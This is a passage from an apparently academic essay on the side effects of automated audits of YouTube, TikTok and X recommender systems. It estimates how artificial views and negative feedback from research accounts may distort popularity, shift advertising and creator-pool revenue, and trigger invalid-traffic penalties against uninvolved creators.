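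Dividing the audit's viewing time by the whole platform's would be worse, because almost any audit would then seem harmless, even if few people watch the videos it uses. The 139 accounts together spent fewer than 840 hours on the site, less than a millionth of the billion hours of daily viewing that YouTube reported in 2017.

The last step, from a tiny share to no effect, is reasonable when V is very large. YouTube abbreviates large view counts in its lists of videos, so seven more views on a million will normally leave the displayed number unchanged. With smaller videos there is a gap in the reasoning, because the share measures how big the disturbance is and not how people respond to it. Suppose that each view brings, on average, r further genuine views, because a higher count attracts someone or the recommender shows the video more often. Those views bring others in turn. If r is below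 1, the k artificial views eventually produce

k(r + r² + r³ + …) = kr / (1 − r)

further views. Seven artificial views lead to fewer than one extra view if r is 0.1, but to 63 if r is 0.9. The true value probably differs from video to video and falls as V grows, since one more view is then less noticeable. There is some reason to think it is above zero. Castaldo and colleagues quote YouTube's own developers, who wrote that their recommender has the secondary effect of "bootstrapping and propagating viral content". But neither Liu and colleagues nor Castaldo and colleagues measured anything like r, and the best evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of website.

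### Experiments on small signals of popularity

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built an online music market where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to see the songs without download counts. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with zero downloads, so a song's popularity could differ between worlds only through chance and visitors' influence on one another.

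The counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and the effect was stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The researchers did not add any fake downloads, but the experiment shows that a few early choices, which could easily have gone otherwise, can affect an item's final rank.

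Salganik and Watts then falsified the counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), which had 12,207 participants. They let a market run until the songs had a genuine ranking, then inverted the ranking in some copies of the market, so that the least popular song displayed the count of the most popular, and so on through the list. Most songs then did better or worse in line with their false rank, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Participants also downloaded fewer songs in the inverted markets, presumably because the false counts led them to music they liked less. False popularity therefore left listeners worse off, as well as the bands whose songs it pushed down.

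An audit interferes much less than inverting a ranking does. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested an intervention closer in size to an audit's. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a social news site, giving one artificial upvote to 4,049, one artificial downvote to 1,942, and no artificial vote to the rest. An upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct a false downvote, so it had no lasting effect on the average score. The site did not order comments by score, so the artificial upvote worked by changing readers' judgement, not by moving the comment to a better place. The size of the effect varied with the topic.

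Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues gave randomly chosen people a first success on four live websites in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they chose 200 projects that had no backers and donated to half of them. Of the projects that received a donation, 70% attracted another backer, compared with 39% of the rest. On the petition site Change.org, they added a dozen signatures to half of a group of new petitions. Of these petitions, 66% gained further signatures, compared with 52% of the others. Favourable ratings of product reviews and awards to Wikipedia editors also led to further favourable ratings and awards. But increasing the size of the initial gift did little to increase later success.

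### How far these results apply to views

Downloads are the closest match to views. Both record that somebody chose an item, and the site displays both counts beside the item. But visitors to the music market could see all 48 songs, whereas a YouTube user sees a small selection made by the recommender, along with a title, a picture and often a familiar channel name. These other cues probably make the count less influential than it was for unknown songs. However, artificial viewing may also affect which videos the recommender selects, which could not happen in the music market.

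A view shows only that the video played, possibly for one frame. Readers have more reason to follow a vote because it expresses approval, so the 25% rise in comment scores is likely to overstate the effect of a single view. A donation is an even stronger signal because the donor has risked money on the project. The dozen signatures are closest in number to the YouTube audit's seven views, but people sign a petition because they support it, and knowing that others have signed is a direct reason to join them.

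The starting points also differ. The Kickstarter projects had no backers, so a single donation took them from no support to some. The nearest equivalent is a video that hardly anyone has watched. None of the four experiments tested a change like the one from 1,000,000 views to 1,000,007, so they are not evidence that such a change has any effect.

The negligible-share argument still holds for popular videos. For new or obscure ones, the experiments undermine its last step, because they repeatedly found that a small artificial advantage led to more genuine success. Van de Rijt and colleagues' finding about larger gifts suggests that a few artificial views are unlikely to set off unlimited growth. But the same finding also strengthens the concern, because if the first few signals have most of the effect, auditors cannot assume that adding only a few views is harmless.

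The creator of a watched video may well gain from the artificial views. The likely losers are creators whose videos compete for the same places in people's recommendations, and viewers who are steered towards something they would not otherwise have chosen. An ethics statement that covers only the watched videos leaves out both groups. Their losses are real even if each is very small and they are spread over so many people that nobody notices.

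### Ten Kyrgyz videos for children

The problem is harder in a language with few viewers. *Empire Amplifier* tested whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian, as many parents there fear. To simulate a child who likes Kyrgyz videos, a program watched the same ten Kyrgyz-language videos in random order, playing each for about five minutes or to the end if it was shorter. The researchers took these videos from the top search results for terms that interest children.

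They analysed 47 runs of this kind in their main browsing experiment. A second experiment, on families who share a device, included 36 runs with a Kyrgyz-speaking child alone and 35 in which a Russian-speaking adult had used the device first. If the list stayed the same throughout, each of the ten videos received at least 118 artificial views, about 17 times as many as a typical video in Liu and colleagues' audit, and up to ten hours of artificial watch time. The table gives the artificial share of views for both audits at several levels of popularity, assuming YouTube counted every view.

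| Genuine views of the video | Share if an audit adds 7 views | Share if an audit adds 118 views |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 200 | 3.4% | 37% |

*Empire Amplifier* does not report how many genuine views the ten videos had or discuss effects on creators. Some of the videos may have been very popular. The Bishkek group D Billions, whose main channel was the 35th most viewed on YouTube in late 2024, also runs a Kyrgyz-language channel with over 600 videos. But the two best-known institutional channels, one run by the state and one by UNICEF, supplied only a fifth of the Kyrgyz children's videos the researchers collected, and the rest came from a wide range of creators. The true shares could lie almost anywhere in the right-hand column.

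Simulated viewers can also have more influence on what the recommender learns when the language is small. More than a hundred simulated children watched the same ten videos, one after another. A system that compares users could infer that the ten belong together and start recommending them to real children who have watched one of them. A hundred such viewers would be a negligible share of the audience for English-language cartoons, but they might be a noticeable share for Kyrgyz ones. The relevant population is the people who watch Kyrgyz children's videos, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's point that auditors are a tiny fraction of a large platform's users doesn't resolve the concern. If the effect were large enough, it could also bias later runs of the audit. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by checking whether the recommendations drift between early and late runs.

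It is unclear whether the effect would be bad. The parents who prompted the study want YouTube to recommend more Kyrgyz videos, and artificial views of Kyrgyz videos would, if anything, push in that direction. The audit also ran at least 113 simulated children who watched ten Russian-language videos. They added nearly as many views, but Russian children's videos have a far larger audience, so the Kyrgyz videos probably received the bigger relative boost. However, that boost went to ten videos already at the top of the search results, and not to Kyrgyz creators further down the list who compete for the same children.

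Ending audits in languages with few speakers would be a poor solution. *Empire Amplifier* points out that most audits concern the United States or Western Europe, and allowing audits only where the audience is huge would make this imbalance worse. The communities with the fewest viewers would then know the least about what platforms recommend to their children.

A better option is to spread the viewing over more videos. The same 1,180 views over a hundred videos would come to about 12 per video instead of 118, and the two institutional channels alone hold over 1,300 hours of material. The drawback is that differences in what YouTube recommends afterwards could then come from differences in what the simulated children watched, which a single shared list rules out. The researchers would need more runs to separate that effect from the others. Liu and colleagues compromised by using five lists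 per topic.

Spreading the views across more videos also makes it easier to include small creators. If researchers decided beforehand to keep artificial views below 0.1% of any video's total, they could add 118 views only to a video with about 118,000 genuine ones, which could rule out much of what is published in Kyrgyz. With 12 views per video, the requirement falls to about 12,000.

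## When artificial views change what creators earn and advertisers pay

Platforms record the views they display separately from the views they pay for. An artificial view can therefore raise a video's public count without affecting any payments. An advertiser can also be charged for an artificial view that the public count leaves out. A view is monetised when the platform credits a creator or charges an advertiser for it. Whether an audit's views are monetised depends on how the platform pays creators, whether the automated accounts see advertisements, and whether the platform detects that the accounts are automated.

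### Why the two counts differ

Many YouTube views carry no advertisement and so earn no advertising income. On channels about gadgets and technology, only 34% of views carry one, according to *What Are Monetized Playbacks on YouTube?* by AIR Media-Tech, a company that manages channels for creators. The share may differ for other subjects. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* warns creators that their earnings per 1,000 views can fall while their views rise, because the extra views may not carry advertisements.

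Conversely, YouTube may record a monetised playback even if the viewer leaves during the opening advertisement, before the video starts. Views and income can also follow different trends over longer periods. Geerling's *YouTube views are down (don't panic)* describes how views on three technology channels dropped sharply in August 2025 while likes and overall revenue held steady.

YouTube's documentation does not make clear exactly which views earn money. The company says that earnings depend on engaged views, its stricter measure. But PPC Land noticed in August 2026 that a YouTube help page applied this measure only to Shorts and treated engaged views and ordinary views as identical on longer videos. So an auditor who knows how many views the accounts generated can't tell from the published rules how many YouTube will pay for.

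### Who pays for one artificial view

On ordinary YouTube videos, creators get 55% of the net advertising revenue and YouTube keeps the rest. If YouTube shows an advertisement to an automated account and counts the view as genuine, the advertiser pays even though no person saw the advertisement, and the creator and YouTube both earn money from it. Other creators lose nothing directly, but an advertiser with a fixed daily budget has slightly less left to spend on their videos.

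Some advertisements are videos that appear among the recommendations. YouTube counts a paid view when somebody clicks one and it starts to play. The advertiser may be a creator with a small budget who is promoting a new video. A program that opens the first item on the homepage could accidentally cost that creator money, so researchers should have it skip anything labelled as sponsored.

YouTube pays Shorts creators from a common pool because advertisements in the Shorts feed run between videos and are not tied to any one video. Each month YouTube adds up the income from these advertisements, sets some aside for music licences and puts the rest into the Creator Pool. It divides the pool within each country according to each creator's share of engaged views, and creators keep 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's example, a country has 100 million engaged views in a month and a pool of £90,000.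 A creator with one million of those views is allocated £900 and keeps £405.

Suppose that creators together keep R pounds from a pool based on N engaged views, and that one creator has v of those views. If an audit adds k views to her Shorts and the pool stays the same size, she gains

R(v + k)/(N + k) − Rv/N = Rk(N − v) / (N(N + k))

and the other creators together lose exactly that amount. In YouTube's example R is £40,500, so one artificial view moves about 0.04 pence and 5,600 of them move about £2.25.

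However, the pool grows if the automated account sees advertisements. If the account brings in as much advertising income per Shorts view as other viewers do, other creators lose no money and the advertisers bear the whole loss. Other creators lose money when the account brings in less than that. YouTube excludes bot views from the calculation, so either loss occurs only if YouTube fails to recognise them.

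From 1 February 2027, only creators with at least 10 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days will share in the Shorts pool. Artificial views of a smaller creator's Shorts will then not earn her money from the pool or reduce what others receive. Smaller creators' public view counts are the easiest to distort, but these creators will have the least money at stake in the pool.

Subscriptions also fund pools that creators share according to watch time and views. YouTube contributes 30% of its net income from Premium, which removes most advertisements, and 60% of its net income from the cheaper Premium Lite. An automated account without a subscription does not affect this money, but researchers who bought subscriptions to spare advertisers could shift the cost to creators. If an automated subscriber watches far more than the average member, the creators it watches receive more money than its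 fee added to the pool, and other creators lose the difference.

TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays creators a rate per qualified view, meaning a unique view of at least five seconds in the For You feed. When TikTok (2024) announced the programme, it required creators to have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. A video starts to earn once it has 1,000 qualified views. TikTok excludes artificial views and views from people who dislike the video. An audit that opens videos from a list of links should therefore generate no rewards, but one that scrolls the For You feed might, unless TikTok recognises the account as automated or the account dislikes the video.

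TikTok pays creators between $0.40 and $1.00 per 1,000 qualified views, according to *How Much Does TikTok Pay Per View in 2026?* (Armstrong, 2026), a blog post by a company that sells music to creators. Because it pays per view, TikTok would seem to bear the cost of artificial views itself, but creators might bear some of it too. A TikTok spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that rewards under an earlier version of the programme depended on average gross revenue as well as qualified views. If artificial views bring in no advertising and so lower that average, TikTok might pay every creator a little less per view, much as in a common pool. TikTok's published formula is too vague to show whether this happens.

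The table assumes that the platform mistakes the artificial view for a genuine one and that the creator is eligible for payment.

| Payment model | Example | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advertising on the video | Ordinary YouTube videos | The video's creator and YouTube | The advertiser |
| Common advertising pool | YouTube Shorts | The Short's creator | Advertisers if the account sees advertisements; other creators if it does not |
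| Common subscription pool | YouTube Premium | The creator of the watched video | Other creators, if the account watches more than an average subscriber |
| Rate per qualifying view | TikTok's Creator Rewards Program | The video's creator | TikTok, or other creators if extra views lower the rate |

The creator of the watched video gains in every row and can lose only if the platform detects that the view was artificial. The most informative experiment on such detection is about ten years old.

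### An experiment on YouTube's payment records

Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, tested how five video platforms, including YouTube and Dailymotion, treated views made by a program. The paper was published in 2016, and the platforms have changed greatly since. The researchers used their own videos, except for two by other people, who gave permission. They gave their own videos meaningless names so that real people would not find them. To check this, they posted 209 such videos on YouTube, and outsiders watched them only 21 times in total over three months.

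To study payments, the researchers enrolled some of their videos in the platforms' advertising programmes. They counted a view by their software as monetised only if the platform showed an advertisement and the software played both the advertisement and the video to the end. On average, YouTube included 7% of the software's views in its public count but 82% in its record of monetised views. Dailymotion included more in its public count (97%) than in its record of monetised views (72%). YouTube had not corrected its figures eleven months later.

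The researchers also acted as advertisers. They made an advertisement and paid YouTube to show it on their own videos, where their program watched it. On two of the videos, YouTube charged them €5.65 for 91 advertisement views, although it publicly counted only 25 views on the same days. More than eight months later, it still had not refunded them. Google's policy at the time offered advertisers credit for invalid clicks found within the past two months.

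YouTube did act on two other videos. It first billed for the advertisement views, but five days after the first of these views it suspended the account through which the uploader would have received advertising income. It also removed the charges and refunded €4.85. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment on one of these videos.

If YouTube still treats the public view count and its billing records differently, advertisers may pay for views that YouTube has removed from the public count, so researchers can't use that count to check whether their views cost anyone money.

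The suspension matters more for audits than the few euros do. A suspended account cannot earn advertising income from any of its videos, including those the program never watched. Marciel and colleagues owned the account, knew why YouTube had suspended it, and had no audience income to lose. In an audit that uses other people's videos, the same penalty would fall on a creator who had not ordered the views and did not know where they came from.

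This would probably happen less often to an ordinary creator. The researchers' advertising campaign was very unusual, since it targeted obscure videos and bid at least 200 times the recommended price. Their videos also had almost no genuine viewers, so nearly all the activity on them was artificial. A few automated views among thousands of real ones would look much less suspicious. But the experiment shows that YouTube can refund the advertiser and penalise the uploader for the same views.

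### What happens to a creator who did not order the views

YouTube's *Invalid traffic on your videos* defines invalid traffic as channel activity that does not come from a real user with genuine interest. An audit's views fit that definition, however good the research. YouTube assesses traffic regardless of who caused it, and it can respond in several ways:

- It does not charge advertisers for the invalid traffic, or refunds them where possible.
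- It withholds the creator's earnings from that traffic, or deducts them from her balance if it has already paid them.
- It delays payments for up to 90 days while it investigates.
- It temporarily shows fewer advertisements on the channel.
- It suspends or permanently disables the payment account if a significant part of the channel's activity is invalid.

The first two responses are fair to everyone, because the creator loses only the money that the artificial views brought in. The others can also cost her income from genuine viewers. YouTube says it keeps recommending the videos while it limits advertising, so her audience may hardly change even as her income falls.

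According to PPC Land (2026), YouTube published answers to creators' questions in April 2026 acknowledging that invalid traffic can affect creators who did nothing wrong. It explained that outsiders sometimes use bots to watch videos systematically for unauthorised purposes, such as training AI models. Audits have a different purpose, but their programs also work through videos systematically, and YouTube's systems have no obvious way to distinguish a university from a company collecting training data.

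Creators can do little to investigate invalid traffic. YouTube's statistics for creators do not show it, and it can look like ordinary visits from search or recommendations. Deleting videos or pausing uploads does not lift a restriction. YouTube says it ends the restriction when its systems find that the risk has fallen, but does not say how long that takes or what level of risk is acceptable.

If YouTube disables the payment account, the creator can appeal, but she must maintain that neither she nor anyone she is responsible for caused the traffic, directly or indirectly. YouTube advises her to name possible causes and explain how she will prevent a recurrence, for instance by ending a contract with a company that sold her views. That advice helps a creator who bought traffic more than one whose videos happened to be in a research sample and who has no misconduct to admit or correct. YouTube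 may refuse to consider a further appeal, and it does not let people whose accounts were disabled for invalid traffic open new ones.

PiunikaWeb (2023) collected public complaints from creators who said YouTube had wrongly cut off their advertising income. One admitted to accidentally clicking on advertisements while answering comments. In Lon.TV's *The Silent Crisis on YouTube*, the owner of a small channel says YouTube sent a notice that it had limited advertising on the channel because of invalid traffic, but did not specify which videos were involved or how much money was at stake. Owners of other small channels reported losing 80% to 90% of their revenue.

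These complaints are weak evidence of how often YouTube penalises innocent people. Only the company can see the traffic, and a creator who had bought views would have good reason to deny it. The complainants also did not trace their trouble to a research audit. YouTube's admission that other people's bots can affect an innocent channel is more persuasive, because the company has no interest in exaggerating the problem.

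TikTok has a rule that focuses more on the creator's own conduct. Its terms for TikTok One, which connects creators with advertisers, forbid creators to generate invalid traffic or let anyone else do so. A creator who doesn't know about an audit has not permitted it. However, these terms don't govern the Creator Rewards Program, and they don't prevent TikTok from removing views it considers artificial.

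The risk from a typical audit is probably low, but it depends on the design. Liu and colleagues' audit, which added only a few views per video, presumably posed less risk than the audit of Kyrgyz children's videos, in which accounts watched the same ten videos repeatedly. Repeated viewing is closer to the systematic viewing YouTube describes. Researchers could reduce the harm from a mistaken penalty by keeping a dated record of every video their accounts watched and giving creators a way to request it. A creator could then explain the views in her appeal, though YouTube would not have to accept the explanation.

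### What an ad blocker prevents

If an ad blocker works, an automated view of an ordinary video costs advertisers nothing, and YouTube has no advertising income to take back from the creator later. The usual complaint that ad blockers deprive creators of income hardly applies, because the automated account would not have visited the video without the audit, whereas a person who blocks advertisements might otherwise have watched them.

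The blocker does not remove the view from the public count, and companies often sponsor a creator directly at a price based on her typical number of views. PPC Land points out that when the public count rises without any change in real attention, a sponsor gets fewer genuine viewers for the same money. Seven extra views would not change the price, but several hundred might if the creator's videos normally get a few thousand.

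Watch time can also help a creator qualify for revenue sharing. YouTube currently requires 4,000 qualified hours in a year from creators who apply with long videos, and will double this for new applicants in February 2027. Seven accounts watching for about nine minutes each add roughly one hour to a video's total. Even if YouTube accepts that time as qualified, it is only 0.025% of the present requirement, so an audit of this size is unlikely to get anyone into the programme.

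When an automated account watches Shorts without an ad blocker, it adds some advertising income to the pool that pays creators, along with its views. If it uses a blocker, it adds no income, but its views may still direct a share of the pool to the creators of the videos it watches. The blocker therefore protects advertisers but shifts the loss to other creators, unless YouTube excludes the views as artificial. The amounts are minute, but researchers who audit a feed of this kind should not describe a blocker as removing every financial effect.

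It is also uncertain whether an ad blocker protects creators from penalties. The answers that YouTube published in April 2026 define invalid traffic by interactions with advertisements. Under that definition, a view without an advertisement should be harmless. However, YouTube's help page uses the broader definition, which covers any activity on the channel that lacks genuine interest. A blocker probably lowers the risk, since YouTube says the penalties are meant to protect advertisers, but the published rules do not guarantee that creators will avoid them.

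Some audits cannot use an ad blocker. Researchers who want to know which advertisements a platform shows to teenagers, for example, have to let the advertisements load. They need other ways to limit and estimate the cost to advertisers.

### What an audit's views might be worth

At 40 videos for each of 140 accounts, Liu and colleagues' audit involved about 5,600 views. Assume that advertisers pay $5 for every 1,000 monetised views, and let p be the fraction of the audit's views for which YouTube charges an advertiser. The total cost to advertisers is then

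(5,600 / 1,000) × $5 × p = $28p

The audit would cost advertisers $28 if YouTube charged for every view, but it probably cost them nothing because every account used an ad blocker. Without a blocker, AIR Media-Tech's figure of 34% would put the cost at about $9.50, although automated accounts may see fewer advertisements than real people do.

Of the $28, creators would receive $15.40 and YouTube would keep the rest. The researchers used 20 lists of 40 videos, so the money would be spread over as many as 800 videos. A video with seven artificial views would account for 3.5 cents of advertising, and its creator would receive just under two cents. Even at $50 per 1,000 views instead of $5, the creator would receive less than 20 cents.

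A penalty would do far more harm. Suppose that a channel earns $1,000 a month and that YouTube's restrictions cost it 80% of that for one month. The $800 loss is nearly 29 times the audit's largest possible direct cost. If an audit had a 3.5% chance of causing one such restriction, the expected loss from the penalty would equal the advertising cost, even if YouTube charged for all 5,600 views. Researchers can't calculate the real probability because YouTube doesn't publish the figures they would need, but an ethics statement that mentions only the few dollars of advertising could leave out most of the harm.

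### Estimates and precautions in other studies

Marciel and colleagues are unusual in estimating advertisers' losses. Other companies' advertisements had also appeared on their videos, and they estimated those advertisers' total loss at less than €6. They could estimate it because they owned the videos and could read the revenue reports. They state that they received no payments. YouTube accepted the results as valid and raised no ethical concerns about the method, and large advertisers' associations welcomed the work. That reaction is understandable, since advertisers lost a few euros and learned that they might be paying for fake views on a much larger scale.

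Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, faced a similar problem on the open web. They made 55,393 Google searches over 40 days to study the AI-written summaries that appear above the results. They had a program visit the pages those summaries cited, partly to see how many carried advertisements, and at least half did. In their ethics appendix, they acknowledge that these visits may have created advertisement impressions and affected advertisers' statistics or revenue. As a precaution, they never clicked on or interacted with an advertisement.

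That precaution protects advertisers who pay for clicks, but not those who pay each time an advertisement appears. Xu and colleagues correctly say that the concern is common across web-measurement studies, but they do not estimate the cost. As a rough estimate, at an assumed price of $5 per 1,000 advertisements, a study that loads 100,000 costs advertisers $500 if nobody filters out the visits. Most research budgets could cover that sum, but the researchers pass it on to companies that have not agreed to pay it.

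The defence that a study's traffic adds very little to existing fraud is partly convincing. Marciel and colleagues cite a 2014 figure from an American advertisers' association that 23% of video advertisement views were fraudulent, and Elovici and colleagues cite a company that attributed 80% of the clicks on its Facebook advertisements to fake accounts or bots. Compared with fraud on this scale, an audit's effect on the statistics of a large advertising campaign is negligible, but its effect on those of a small campaign may not be.

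Auditors of recommender systems usually watch strangers' videos, so they cannot read the revenue reports for those videos, as Marciel and colleagues did for theirs. But they can have each account record whether an advertisement appeared and how long it played. From that record and an assumed price, they can calculate an upper limit on what advertisers paid. The record would also show whether an ad blocker had worked, which Liu and colleagues' description of their browser settings does not establish.

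## When negative feedback is used against creators' work

An artificial view usually helps the video's creator, at least until the platform objects to it. Negative feedback, a signal that a user does not want an item, works against the creator, and using an ad blocker does not reduce the harm. The harm depends largely on whether the platform uses the signal only to adjust the sender's own feed or also to decide what other people see.

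### Four ways to reject a video

Liu and colleagues' accounts rejected videos in four ways, which YouTube offered in different places when they ran their audit.

| Action | Where a user finds it | What the user rejects | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | Thumbs-down button on the video's own page | One video | The creator sees the total, but since 2021 the public has not |
| "Not interested" | Menu on a recommended video | One recommendation | No public count |
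| "Don't recommend channel" | The same menu | Everything from one channel | No public count |
| Deletion from watch history | An "X" beside the video on the history page | The record of the user's own view | No public count |

YouTube does not appear to give creators a count of the last three either. A creator who checks her statistics may notice three unexplained dislikes, but she would not learn that somebody had told YouTube to stop recommending her channel.

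Liu and colleagues count deletion as a negative interaction, and so probably judge their own audit too harshly. The deleted entry recorded a view that the audit had added, so removing it may simply return the recommender to roughly its earlier state.

Accounts can also reject videos by skipping them, without pressing anything. Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok accounts skipped videos after 0.2 to 2 seconds, and skipping alone nearly halved the share of cooking videos in their feeds. Their baseline accounts, which expressed no interest in anything, skipped every video, so they may have sent weak negative feedback about hundreds of videos.

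In their ethics section, Kaplan and colleagues write that they interacted with TikTok only by watching videos, and that they avoided likes, comments and follows to limit their effect on its algorithms. This leaves out the "Not Interested" marks, which were central to their method. Two accounts in the first cooking experiment probably made about 19 such marks, and 30 accounts in the main experiment marked videos the same way. The omission is understandable if the button is a private setting, but TikTok has not published enough for outsiders to know whether it is.

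### How far a rejection travels

Feedback from one account could change what three groups of people see:

- the user of that account;
- users with similar habits, if the recommender system learns from one person's choices what others may want;
- everyone, if the platform lowers a general score for the video or channel.

Researchers have good evidence only about how negative feedback affects the feed of the account that gives it. Mozilla's 2022 study of YouTube, *Does This Button Work?*, drew on 22,722 volunteers who used a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to recommended videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of the four signals in the table or, for a comparison group, nothing. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, deletion from history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%, according to The Independent's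 *YouTube's 'dislike' button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*. Mozilla measured this by checking whether YouTube kept suggesting the kind of video a volunteer had rejected, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*.

The 11% for "Not interested" is far below the 88% that Liu and colleagues measured. They used new accounts, each with a single interest, and tried to press the button 40 times in a row. Mozilla's volunteers had their own viewing histories and may have kept watching the kind of video they had rejected. YouTube objected that Mozilla's method ignored how the controls work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. Both figures could be right for the conditions of their studies.

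Liu and colleagues also checked which channels the remaining unwanted videos came from. After "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of the homepage came from channels the account had rejected, but 16–24% still came from other channels on the same topic. After "Not interested", only 0–10% came from those other channels. YouTube therefore seems to use the rejection of one video as information about similar creators. This doesn't harm those creators in an automated account's feed, because no person is looking at it, but it would matter if YouTube applied the same inference to real viewers' feeds.

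Mozilla, Liu and colleagues, and Kaplan and colleagues measured only the feeds of accounts that had sent the feedback, so their results are compatible with either no effect on other users or a substantial one. Some wider effect seems likely, because YouTube also uses "not interested" to measure a video's appeal.

The design of these audits could make any effect on similar users worse than one would expect from the number of clicks. An account that has just watched 40 antitheist videos looks like a fan of antitheism. If it then rejects such videos, a system that compares users might predict that people with this history, who are the creators' most likely audience, are losing interest. This is a conjecture, though it follows from how collaborative filtering works.

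### What X's published code shows

X has published much more about its use of negative feedback. In the code that Twitter, as X was then called, released in 2023, predicted negative feedback had a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this, because it lets people improve their feeds by telling the system what they don't want. The version released in January 2026 estimated how likely each viewer was to mark a post "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it, and gave these predictions negative weights, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of such predictions:

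score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take one action, such as liking the post, and each w is the weight X gives that action. X then makes some further adjustments. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow range just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a better balance.

In the newest release, from around the start of December 2026, a like has a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" has a weight of −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code. In the August code, the weight for "not interested" was −43.2, and the weight for a like was 0.5 according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The penalty has grown, but it is slightly milder relative to a like, having fallen from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79.

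One click on "not interested" does not cancel 79 likes, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why a similar claim about reports is wrong. The weights multiply predictions about the person who may see the post, not clicks that other people have already made. The penalty is "Not a fine per tap," as Mick puts it, so an automated account's click does not take 55.72 points off a post's score for everyone.

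The click could still affect other people indirectly, by changing the predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* acknowledges that coordinated reports might affect the model's training, or moderation and safety systems outside the formula. Small changes in the predictions would then matter because the weight is so large. If X predicts a 5% chance that a viewer will like a post, that adds about 0.035 points, and a rise of only 0.06 percentage points in the predicted chance of "not interested" would cancel it.

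A large model learns from so many clicks that a few should normally change a prediction by much less than that. They might have more influence on posts by a little-known author, about whom the model has little other information. The code alone can't show how large the effect is, because it also depends on X's training data. Researchers who examined the January release made a similar but broader complaint in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

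### Three negative interactions per video

Liu and colleagues expected the number of negative interactions they injected, at most three per video, to be small beside the authentic ones, but they do not say how many authentic ones there were. That number may be far lower than the number of views, since most people who don't enjoy a video presumably just leave. If a fraction q of a video's V genuine viewers send a negative signal, then k injected signals make up

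k / (qV + k)

of the total. The table gives this share for three injected signals. The two values of q are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Genuine views | Share if 1 viewer in 100 sends a negative signal | Share if 1 viewer in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 75% |
| 200 | 60% | 94% |

Three more views would be negligible for a video with 10,000 views, but three more rejections might be a quarter of all the rejections it ever received.

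The true rate also differs between buttons. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 94% of American adults who use YouTube knew of "Dislike" but only 35% knew of "Don't recommend channel". Genuine clicks on the less familiar button are probably rarer, so an artificial one would stand out more.

Some features of the audit support the researchers' expectation of a small effect. Only one account per condition used each list, so a typical video probably received one dislike and one deletion, plus any further rejections from accounts that encountered it on the homepage. Political channels also attract opponents, who may give them many genuine dislikes. The researchers' expectation is very likely right for a well-known partisan channel.

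However, limiting rejections per video does not limit how many a channel receives. Leaving out deletions, the 20 accounts for each topic could each send up to 40 rejections, or 800 per topic. If these were spread evenly over 100 channels, each would receive eight, but a few channels that dominated the homepages could have received dozens. This matters if YouTube also judges channels as a whole. Liu and colleagues do not report the largest number of rejections any channel received.

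Viewers are also unlikely to correct false dislikes, because YouTube hides dislikes from them. In the experiment with artificial votes on comments, readers could see the votes and tended to correct false downvotes.

Researchers could estimate part of what the audits of user controls left out by asking creators with audiences of different sizes for their dislike totals. If every creator whose work would be put at risk agreed, researchers could also measure the effect of negative feedback. They would send it about some of the creators' videos, chosen at random, and compare how often YouTube then showed each video to other people.

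### What lost visibility costs a creator

Duffy and Meisner (2022), in *Platform governance at the margins*, interviewed 30 creators who worked mainly on TikTok and Instagram. Most belonged to historically disadvantaged groups or made stigmatized content, such as sex work. Several described sudden drops in their audience that no platform had explained. One, who sells crystals and alternative healing on Instagram, said of such a period that "it was almost like they were killing my business".

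Many of the creators suspected a "shadowban", meaning that a platform hides or demotes someone's posts without saying so. They could not see the cause, so they guessed. A gamer noticed that TikTok showed his videos to more people after he bleached his dark hair, though he admitted that the videos might have improved. Others changed what they made. A transgender comedian felt she had to "walk on eggshells" whenever she mentioned her community, and a voice actor who had talked about race on TikTok had more or less stopped trying.

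These reactions suggest a harm beyond lost views. If an audit's rejections did reduce a creator's audience, she would have no reason to suspect university researchers. She might decide that the platform disapproved of her subject and stop covering it. Some interviewees also believed that hostile users had reported their videos to silence them, and a burst of artificial dislikes could look much the same.

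The interviews show what creators believe and fear, not how often platforms demote them. Duffy and Meisner looked for people willing to discuss such experiences, partly through hashtags like #shadowbanned, so the 30 interviewees are likely to be unhappier than most creators. None traced a loss to an audit. Still, most creators have few viewers to lose. Duffy and Meisner cite an estimate that the top 3% of YouTube channels receive 90% of the viewing.

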